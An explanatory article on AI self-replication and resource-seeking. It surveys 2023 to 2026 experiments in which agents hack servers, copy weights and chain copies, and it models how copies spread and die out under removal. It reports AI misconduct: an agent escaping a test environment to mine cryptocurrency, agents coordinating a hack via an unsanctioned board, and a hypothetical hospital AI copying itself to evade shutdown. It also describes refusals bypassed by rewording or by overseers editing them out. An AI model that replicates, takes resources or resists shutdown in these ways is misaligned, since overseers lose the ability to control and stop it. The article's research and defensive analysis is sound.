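# Self-replicating, resource-seeking AI compared with single AI systems indifferent to their own survival

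## What are the two kinds of system, and how do they differ?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that can operate a computer may be able to set up a working copy of itself on another computer. It may also try to gain money, computing power or access that its task does not require. A system that did both could spread beyond the reach of the people who built it. At the other extreme, a system runs where its operator started it, works on its task, and makes no effort to keep running, spread or gain anything. Self-copying and resource-seeking are separate differences between the two, because a system can do either without the other.

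### Models, agents and copies

A modern AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness (often called "scaffolding"), which is software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, and the model writes out the next action. The harness carries it out, for instance by running a command, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for another action. A model working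 in such a loop is called an agent.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, count three parts in a copy of an agent: the weights, the harness and the prompt, meaning the written instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly defines self-replication as an agent deploying, without human supervision, a complete, functional replica of its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in on other machines. By that standard, an agent that installs somebody else's model on a new machine has not replicated itself. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested did this because they ran on Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay with their developers. They installed the open-weight model Qwen instead.

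### Two meanings of "indifferent"

"Indifferent" can describe a system whose behaviour takes no account of harm to people, or one that makes no effort to affect whether it continues, spreads or gains resources. A system can be indifferent in either sense without being indifferent in the other.

In one of the 2023 tests, an agent came close to being a system that disregards people and is indifferent to its own survival. Kinniment and colleagues told the agent, which was built on GPT-4, to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the agent's emails. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse unethical requests, and it refused ten times during the run, in about 6% of its actions. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a line such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent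 continued working towards the harmful goal. The run ended when the task ended.

A hypothetical system that manages drug orders for a hospital shows the reverse. Its designers have trained it to protect patients above all else. Before a planned shutdown, it copies itself to a second server because some patients would otherwise miss a dose. Its concern for people makes it persist, and the staff who wanted it off now have a copy to shut down too.

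From here on, "indifferent" refers only to a system's own survival, copying and resources, not to how it treats people. A "drive" is a stable tendency to bring something about across many situations, whatever the cause, and the word implies no feelings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, warns that calling such systems "threat actors" risks anthropomorphising them, and the word "drive" carries the same risk.

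### Ability, drive and number

Discussions of self-replicating AI often conflate a system's ability to copy itself, any drive to persist or gather resources, and the number of copies running.

Air and colleagues separate the first two as capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries). Their experiments measure only capability. So did the 2023 tests, in which overseers edited out refusals because the researchers wanted to know what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. An agent that reliably copies itself on command may never do so unasked, and another may try and fail. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* made a related point in July 2026, arguing that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that the system in question had done exactly what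 it was told.

Many cases fall between obeying an instruction and deciding independently to escape. An agent may take resources that nobody offered it because they help with its task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which agents balance the load on a service while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. Extra copies would help with that job, so an agent that makes them might have a drive to do so, or might be interpreting its assignment overzealously. Observing the same agent on unrelated tasks would help to tell which, since a drive should show up there too.

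Resource-seeking has also occurred without any report of copying. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba described in December 2025 an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, so the agent was seeking resources, but one episode is not enough to establish a stable tendency.

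The number of copies is a further distinction, and it makes "single" ambiguous. A developer can run one file of weights as thousands of instances at once, each serving a different user. Even one task may involve several instances. In the more complex harness that Kinniment and colleagues built, an agent could delegate work to subagents, which started with a blank memory and exchanged messages with it.

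Instances can also begin to act together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over a week in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (walled-off test environments) used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents used it to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was already running the agents in parallel, so they did not have to copy themselves to reach that number.

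The two kinds of system are therefore better distinguished by who creates the copies and who can stop them than by the number of instances. Below, a "single" system is one whose instances all come from its operator and run on machines that the operator can switch off. By that definition, the 1,200 agents count as a single system, because OpenAI could stop all of them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the opposite situation, in which small models spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Zhou and Freeman argue that people would struggle to stop a replicator of this kind, since switching off any one machine or data centre would leave the rest running.

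### Four cases

Two of these distinctions, whether a system copies itself and whether it seeks resources, give four cases. Three have real examples, but the example of a system that does both is still hypothetical. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), by October 2026 AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of a test environment, but had not achieved full escape.

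| Case | Sets up copies of itself? | Seeks resources beyond its task? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single and indifferent | No | No | An agent lists the ten most-read BBC articles, returns the list and stops (Kinniment and colleagues) |
| Single and resource-seeking | No | Yes | An experimental agent mines cryptocurrency without permission (Live Science) |
| Replicating only on instruction | Yes | No | An agent follows a prompt to break into a server, copy itself there and repeat (Air and colleagues) |
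| Replicating and resource-seeking | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical: an escaped agent earns money and rents computers for further copies |

The agent that replicates on instruction fits its row less well than the table suggests. It takes over other people's computers, which are resources, but it does so because that is its task. In one run, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to an agent on one machine. The agent copied itself to a second machine and passed the prompt along, and the copies did the same until the researchers ended the experiment after three hops. Every copy carried the prompt, so deleting it from the original machine would not have affected the others.

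Once copies are loose, a standing order to spread can thus have the same effect as a drive to spread. The difference matters more before then. An indifferent system starts to spread only if a person tells it to, whether from malice or by mistake, so precautions can focus on people and their instructions. A system with a drive to spread might start on its own during ordinary work. Air and colleagues therefore treat AI worms that people release and agents that replicate on their own as separate threats. *Signals in the Noise* covers only AI outside human control and excludes systems that people direct.

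### Where the contrast comes from

The idea that self-copying sets a technology apart is older than today's AI. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued for it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics that Wired published in April 2000. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified destructive self-replication as Joy's main concern.

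Joy explained the reasoning to Casey Walker that year in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. People in a factory can make a bomb "that someone else would then set off". It explodes once, and doing more harm requires another bomb and another decision. A flu virus, by contrast, takes over part of a person's body to copy itself, then spreads to the next person. A robot that could build more robots would resemble a wild species such as the rabbit. Whoever releases something that replicates itself can do harm "far beyond the scale of the initial act", and may find it impossible to get rid of afterwards.

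Joy also expected these technologies to become largely a matter of computation, and so easy to use that almost anyone could make a replicator. Joy thought defenders would have to stop every virus. Joy worried less about malice than about an ordinary business venture leading to a disaster that nobody had foreseen. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) rejected Joy's proposal to give up the research. Kurzweil held that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

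Joy's argument is only about copying. A flu virus doesn't plan or stockpile resources, so the analogy can't show whether resource-seeking makes a replicator worse. The bomb is also a poor analogy for a single AI agent, because a bomb acts once, while an agent keeps acting as long as it runs and can try something else when an attempt fails. The two kinds of system may well differ less for AI than for the technologies Joy had in mind.

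Resources entered the definition in 2023. Kinniment and colleagues worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of four abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

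- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The researchers left a system's ability to steal its own weights from its developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after a leak or theft, when the weights might be freely available. They worried about what a system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Copies could spend what they earned on more copies or on training more capable successors, and even crude crimes such as ransomware could do serious damage at that scale. The agents they tested were far from capable of this.

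Later researchers have defined autonomous replication differently. In RepliBench, a set of tests, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide it into obtaining resources, extracting model weights, replicating onto computers and persisting there. Their list includes weight theft, which the 2023 definition omitted. Zhou and Freeman still used the 2023 term in October 2026, but more loosely, for a model that deploys and propagates itself without human control. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

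These definitions all cover what a system can do, but not whether it would do so unprompted. A definition that combines copying with earning money also cannot show how much each contributes to the danger. The comparison therefore needs to address three questions. How much risk do copying and resource-seeking each add, and do they add more together than separately? Is a system without these drives easier to contain, even though it may still do harm? Which measures work against a system that stays where its operator put it, and which work against one that has spread?

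## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

AI agents can copy themselves to other computers in laboratory tests, and in 2026 researchers recorded agents doing so after breaking into the receiving computer on their own. Every test so far has made copying easier than it would be outside the laboratory. To copy itself, an agent has to find a computer, get into it, move its files there and start the copy, and researchers can do any of these steps for it in advance. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know which steps the agent did itself.

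### The first tests

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published results on AI self-replication in December 2024 and again in 2025. International statements on AI safety had named self-replication as one of a few lines that AI should not cross, and the team argued that some models had already crossed it. They counted a trial as a success if a running AI system created a second one that had the same functions and kept running separately from the first.

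Air and colleagues report that in the 2025 work by Pan and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in copying itself 70% of the time. The "32B" means that the model's weights contain 32 billion numbers, called parameters. Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the machine that would receive the copy, so it didn't have to find a machine or break into one. It still had to copy files, start programs and fix whatever went wrong, much as a system administrator would. The result showed that a model anyone could download had this modest skill.

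The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides autonomous replication into four abilities. Its test suite, RepliBench, covers them with 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI's researchers thought early detection worthwhile because the consequences could range from a nuisance like "a particularly malignant spam bot" to costly cyberattacks, and Black and colleagues warned that such harms may be especially hard to reverse.

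In 2025, Black and colleagues ran five of the most capable models of the day through these tasks. They concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

The tests allowed a generous ten tries and covered each task separately, so an agent could score well on them and still almost always fail at the whole process. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of four stages would get through all four in a row only about 6% of the time. AISI's measure of replication ability nevertheless rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues, who then tried to test the stages together.

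### Breaking in, then copying

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. In their main experiment, published in May 2026, a server held two sealed-off compartments that behaved like separate computers. One ran the agent, and the other ran a website with a single security flaw the researchers had planted. A written prompt told the agent to get into the second computer and install a full copy of the model and its harness there, without further help. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered test questions.

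The study included more than 1,000 experiments, with 22 wordings of the prompt. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced one, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of its runs.

These agents installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than their own models, so Opus 4.6's 81% measures how well it can break into a simple target and set up another developer's model there. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to indicate what open-weight models may do once they catch up.

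The Qwen agents did copy their own weights. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, was one of the smallest, and it produced a working copy in 33% of runs. It needs only one data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The table shows how the Claude and Qwen agents did at three stages of the process, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights there | Got a copy working |
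|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% (6 of 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% (29 of 36) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% (0 of 25) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% (16 of 48) |

The Claude models improved only at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took over the target every time but usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but then could not get the copy to answer. Against targets this weak, installing a large piece of software was harder for these models than hacking.

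Qwen3.5-122B had a similar difficulty. After taking control of the target, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, because a single session would have filled its context window (the text it can take in at once). In half of the runs that got that far, the second agent never started. Later failures usually came from overfull sessions or transfers that timed out. Air and colleagues regard these as problems of set-up more than ability, and a better harness might fix them.

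Comparisons between the families need some care because their tasks differed. The Claude and GPT agents did the whole job in one session and had to move Qwen3.5-122B's 119 gigabytes of weights, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller file. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B therefore both scored 33%, but on different tasks. The samples are also small. Sixteen successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

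Leaving out refusals also raises the rates. With refusals included, Opus 4.6's rate falls from 81% to 72%, Qwen3.6-27B's from 33% to 27%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 15%. Excluding them makes sense in a test of capability, particularly because rewording the request often got around a refusal. Anyone with an open model's weights can also remove its safety training.

A system can keep spreading only if its copies can also copy themselves, so Air and colleagues tested whether they could. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had taken over, restarted it as the attacker, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of first-round runs, 9% of second-round runs and 6% of third-round runs. The copies took full control of the target in at least 94% of the later runs, compared with 64% in the first round, but again failed mostly at moving and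 starting the model. In a stricter version, each model had to launch its own copy without help from the researchers' software. This worked in 2 of 32 runs for Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 for Qwen3.6-35B.

In the best-known result, a single prompt led Qwen3.6-27B to copy itself in a chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It reached the fourth machine in 2 hours 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw at each of the three hops, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped. This single demonstration proves that such a chain is possible, but it can't establish how often one would succeed.

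The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall or software that detects intruders. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine where anyone who broke into the website could read them, which real websites rarely do. The prompt specified the target, and every target had a GPU big enough for the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, but they did not test this.

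### A worm in a simulated company

A month later, a team led from the University of Toronto tested an agent that had to find its targets within a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of flaws. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, depended on a flaw that already had a patch, and installing the patch stopped it. The Toronto worm used a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it, so no single patch would have been enough.

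The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm started on one attacking machine and had no information about the rest of the network. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and the researchers did not retrain the model. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each.

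On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and two runs reached a seventh generation.

Despite these totals, the agent was rather clumsy. It identified a machine's flaw in 82% of attempts but broke in only 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it had chosen a suitable approach but then made a mistake in the code, such as misplacing a quotation mark. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try again, and copies shared any passwords they found. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's spread to this persistence, which suggests that success rates for single attempts, like those in the Palisade experiments, may understate what a group of copies can do over a week.

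Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published documents about the flaws, the agent took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A replicator can therefore exploit weaknesses its model did not learn about in training, and can start doing so before many organisations have installed the patch.

Most of the worm's copies had no weights. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and copies on the other 28 were designed to query a model running on a captured GPU machine. In the main experiments, even those five machines did not run the model. The team had 30 GPUs for all its simulated networks, so it pooled them, and every copy used the model running on that pool. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore counts working copies of the harness, all of which depended on computing power that the researchers supplied.

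Guan and colleagues tested full copying separately, on machines with their own GPUs. The worm installed the model, got it running and launched a new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. This provides most of the missing evidence, but nobody has yet observed the whole network experiment running on captured GPUs alone. The researchers acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in their main runs than it would have if all its copies had to wait for one or two captured machines.

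The researchers also gave the worm purpose-built tools for packaging and launching itself. Without them, the agent kept making errors when installing its software on unfamiliar systems. With them, it launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into, and the model stepped in only when the automatic installation failed. In the Palisade tests, the agents had to work out the copying for themselves, and most of them failed at that step. Someone releasing such a worm could write such tools once and include them in every copy, but an agent that escaped on its own would have to write them itself or do without.

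The agent sometimes altered its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore could not trust the worm's logs, so they checked each machine from outside to see whether a copy was running.

Every machine on the network had at least one flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone monitoring it. If only one machine in a hundred had been vulnerable, the worm would have spent most of its week trying machines it could not enter. Guan and colleagues say they tested whether the agent could reason about realistic flaws, not whether it could pick out rare vulnerable machines or survive a defender's response.

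### Small models on household devices

Both of these replicators needed access to powerful GPUs. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published experiments on whether a replicator could work without them. They suggested that models small enough to run on household devices might be only months away from being able to replicate. They based this on several separate tests, none of which covered the whole replication process.

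In one test, the researchers checked whether a useful model would run on such devices at all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of 500 tokens would take more than 20 minutes. According to a Chinese account of the work, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers did the splitting and installing by hand. The test therefore shows that the boxes can run such a model, if very slowly, but not whether an agent could get itself onto them.

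Another test measured whether an agent could install a model on different kinds of hardware. Programs often fail on a new machine because its chips or software differ from what their developers expected, but an agent can read the error message and try something else. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B install Llama 3.1 8B on nine kinds of hardware, including a Mac, a small hobbyist board and a PC with a gaming graphics card, and it succeeded on eight. Because Qwen was installing a different model, this test also measured installation rather than self-copying.

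Notes from earlier attempts made the small model better at this. When an agent got stuck, the harness started a fresh one and gave it its predecessors' notes on errors and attempted fixes. 量子位 reports that over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% in the first to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did not help, because the small model could not formulate the right questions. If the effect of the notes carries over to real devices, a population of copies could become better at spreading without any of them becoming more intelligent.

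The experiment closest to real replication ran behind a firewall on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence.

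The study's critics objected mainly to this experiment. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the test "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

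Zhou and Freeman had disclosed several of these limits themselves. They wrote that the missing login made their result an upper bound on success against real devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Zhou and Freeman also reported that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. It placed Llama 3.1 8B on them instead.

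Kurtzer's objection that the agents were told to spread matters if the question is whether AI will do this unasked, but the experiment tested capability, and a criminal could give the same instruction. The objection that the machines were open is more serious, because the agents did not have to break in. The machines do resemble some real devices, though, since cheap gadgets often have poor security.

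The biggest problem for the headline is that GLM-5.2, the model that made the decisions, never left its separate server. Turning off that server would presumably have ended the spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman warn of a replicator with no central point to shut off. By the definition used here, GLM-5.2 distributed another model and did not replicate itself. Kurtzer is right about that, but it does not follow that AI models cannot yet self-replicate. Five months earlier, Qwen3.6-27B had copied its own weights through three break-ins, on machines with data-centre GPUs. No published experiment has shown a model copying itself this way on household hardware.

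Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer have been improving quickly, and if they continue at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index notes that the researchers call this a rough estimate. Repeating the tests on the small models available in early 2027 would show whether it was right. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2, it would still face the login problem, and its copies would still have to run at about the speed of the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double in number.

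### Copies without weights

Agents can also spread without copying their model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, considers agents that copy only the files holding their instructions and memories. In its example, a woman named Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to set up the server, installs the same freely available harness and copies its files across. The new agent behaves like the old one, and because the model stays where it is, nobody has to move 119 gigabytes or find a GPU.

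An agent of this kind could run on any model it can reach over the internet, including the strongest commercial ones, so the technical barriers are much lower than in the experiments above. But if the copies rely on a commercial model, its developer can notice the traffic and cut them off. Guan and colleagues chose an open-weight model for their worm partly because no company could cut off the worm's access to it.

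SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three instances of one Claude model had competing goals for the same piece of software and used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was an ordinary program that contained no model, so the agents themselves did not spread.

### Targets, money and defenders

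The three groups that published in 2026 used different models, harnesses and networks, and none reran another's experiment. Palisade released its prompts, software and records, so other researchers can rerun its experiment. The Toronto team, which ran the most extensive experiment, has kept its worm's code private for fear of misuse. Its work is therefore the hardest for outsiders to check for now, though the team is arranging for vetted researchers to request access.

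No experiment has yet shown a system that finds its own targets in the wild, covers its own costs and survives attempts to remove it. The Toronto worm came closest to finding its own targets in the wild, since it searched its network without a map, but the network was small and every machine on it was vulnerable. The worm did not have to search the internet for the few machines that are both open to attack and able to run a model.

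The end-to-end tests did not involve money. The researchers provided the machines, the electricity and, in Toronto, the pool of GPUs. RepliBench tests whether agents can obtain resources, but in exercises separate from the copying. A replicator that steals all its computing power may not need money, but it depends entirely on finding machines to steal from.

The tests also had no active defenders. In the Palisade tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up and left signs that a watchful administrator could have noticed, such as a very large file transfer and a sudden rise in GPU use. The Toronto worm ran for a week at a time on a network whose owners did not intervene, and its designers had deliberately not taught it to hide.

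## How fast could copies spread, and when would they die out?

Whether a population of AI copies grows or dies out depends on two rates. The copying rate, b, is the number of working copies that each live copy makes per day. The removal rate, d, is the share of live copies that defenders shut down per day. The population tends to grow until it runs short of usable machines if b is larger than d, but it shrinks to nothing if d is larger, however capable each copy is. Nobody has measured either rate for AI outside a laboratory, but past computer worms show how such outbreaks behave.

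### Copying against removal

A population of N copies makes bN new copies a day and loses dN. It therefore changes by (b − d)N a day, and a population that starts at N₀ reaches, on average,

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

after t days. Its doubling time is ln 2/(b − d) days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. A copy lasts 1/d days on average and makes b/d further copies in that time, so the population grows only if each copy more than replaces itself. Mathematicians call this a birth-death model and also use it for bacteria and infectious diseases.

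The average hides a good deal of luck at the start, when defenders might find the only copy before it has copied itself. Let q be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either defenders remove the copy before it reproduces, which has probability d/(b + d), or it makes a second copy first, which has probability b/(b + d). In the second case, two lines have to die out instead of one, and the probability of that is q². Therefore

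q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d).

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is larger than d, the line dies out with probability d/b. Otherwise it is certain to die out. A group of n copies dies out only if all n lines do, so the probability is (d/b) to the power n.

A system that does not copy itself has b = 0. Its operator may run a thousand instances, but no instance makes another, so removing them all stops the system. If removal is delayed, the system has longer to do harm, but it doesn't make more copies for defenders to find.

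### A worked example

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. If it takes three days when nobody removes copies, b is 0.69/3, or about 0.23 copies a day. The table shows what happens as defenders get faster.

| Average life of a copy | Removal rate per day | Population, on average | Chance that one copy's line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | Doubles every 3 days | 0% |
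| 10 days | 0.10 | Doubles every 5.3 days | 43% |
| 4.3 days | 0.23 | Stays level | 100% |
| 2 days | 0.50 | Halves every 2.6 days | 100% |

If defenders take an average of 4.3 days to remove a copy, each copy makes one more on average before its removal, so the expected number of copies stays level. If copies last two days on average, each makes less than half a copy, and a single escape leads to an average of fewer than two copies in total, counting the first. If copies last ten days, their number tends to grow, though a lone copy and all its descendants still have a 43% chance of dying out. With ten copies at the start, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,000.

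Air and colleagues base the ten-day figure on a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, in which organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. It is only a rough guide, because detection comes before removal, and an administrator might notice a program that occupies a whole GPU sooner than a quiet human intruder.

The example also shows how much early detection helps. If no copies are removed, one copy becomes about ten in ten days and about a thousand in thirty. The outbreak has a fair chance of dying out by luck if defenders start on the first day, even if they remove copies slowly, but if they start on the tenth day they have to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

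Even fast removal may not eliminate unauthorised copies if new ones keep escaping. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a coding agent whose developers allow it to copy itself for large tasks. A few copies start spawning outside the permitted environment, and monitoring removes them fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every unauthorised line dies out, but the expected number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding and producing more escapes. If copies escape at a steady rate, the expected number levels off. In the example above, if one copy escaped every day and each copy lasted two days, about four would be loose at any time.

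### The ceiling on growth

Exponential growth cannot last, because each copy needs a machine able to run the model. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, so the number of copies could conceivably double every hour if every copy always had a suitable target ready. One copy would then become about 17 million within a day, but usable machines would run out long before the day was over.

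The usual correction multiplies the copying rate by the share of usable machines that are still free. If K is the number of usable machines, the population changes by

bN(1 − N/K) − dN

a day. Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as copies run into machines that other copies already occupy. Epidemiologists call the resulting S-shaped curve logistic growth. It levels off at K(1 − d/b). In the example with ten-day lives, copies would end up on about 57% of usable machines, with defenders clearing machines as fast as copies took them over.

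*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, applies this kind of formula to 40,000 installations of the agent software OpenClaw. It assumes that occasional manual checks clear 5% of infected agents each round of contacts. The attack then spreads 21 to 32 times as fast as operators remove it, which implies that about 95% to 97% of agents end up infected. By the same formula, clearing half the infected agents each round would still leave roughly 36% to 58% infected.

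These projections assume that an attack can return to a machine after defenders have cleaned it, so cleaning raises d without changing K. If defenders also patch the flaw, the machine no longer counts toward K. An outbreak in 2001 showed how much this difference matters.

### What past worms did

At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris released the first worm to cause widespread havoc. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that Andy Sudduth of Harvard University posted a warning more than six and a half hours later, as computers across the United States were slowing to a halt. The worm infected several thousand machines. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* estimated that this was about 10% of the internet at the time.

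The Code Red worm, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, spread much faster once its copies duplicated less of one another's work. In the first version, every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so copies kept trying machines that others had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. On 19 July a new version appeared in which each copy drew its own random list. The program was otherwise the same, but this version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

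Restarting a computer removed Code Red, but the machine could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch, which Microsoft had released on 26 June, more than three weeks before the main outbreak. Moore, Shannon and claffy probed a random sample of the infected machines every day and found that the number of patched ones rose by an average of only 1.5% a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. The worm had been programmed to pause and was expected to resume on 1 August. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after it resumed.

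The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster than Code Red. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Its growth followed a logistic curve until its own traffic clogged the networks and copies began to compete for bandwidth.

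Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, but *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) notes that the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine by then. Uncontrolled copying can do serious harm even when the copies do nothing else. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals.

WannaCry spread within days in 2017, encrypting files and disrupting Britain's National Health Service. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months. The patch had also been available for months when NotPetya used the same flaw later that year and caused more than $10 billion in damage. In all the outbreaks from 2001 onwards, defenders had a remedy before the worm arrived but had not applied it widely enough.

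### Heavier, slower and harder to block

Slammer spread quickly because it was small. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which it could send without waiting for a reply. A computer with a connection of 100 megabits a second could in principle send more than 30,000 such packets a second. Over the same connection, the 119 gigabytes that some of Air and colleagues' agents had to move would take more than two and a half hours. Data centres have faster connections, but moving that much data would still take far longer than sending Slammer.

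An AI worm also has to work out how to attack each target. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of calls to its model per target and took about five days to reach half of its 33-machine network. The researchers expect such attacks to get faster as models and hardware improve. Unlike Slammer, a slow worm gives people time to investigate and respond.

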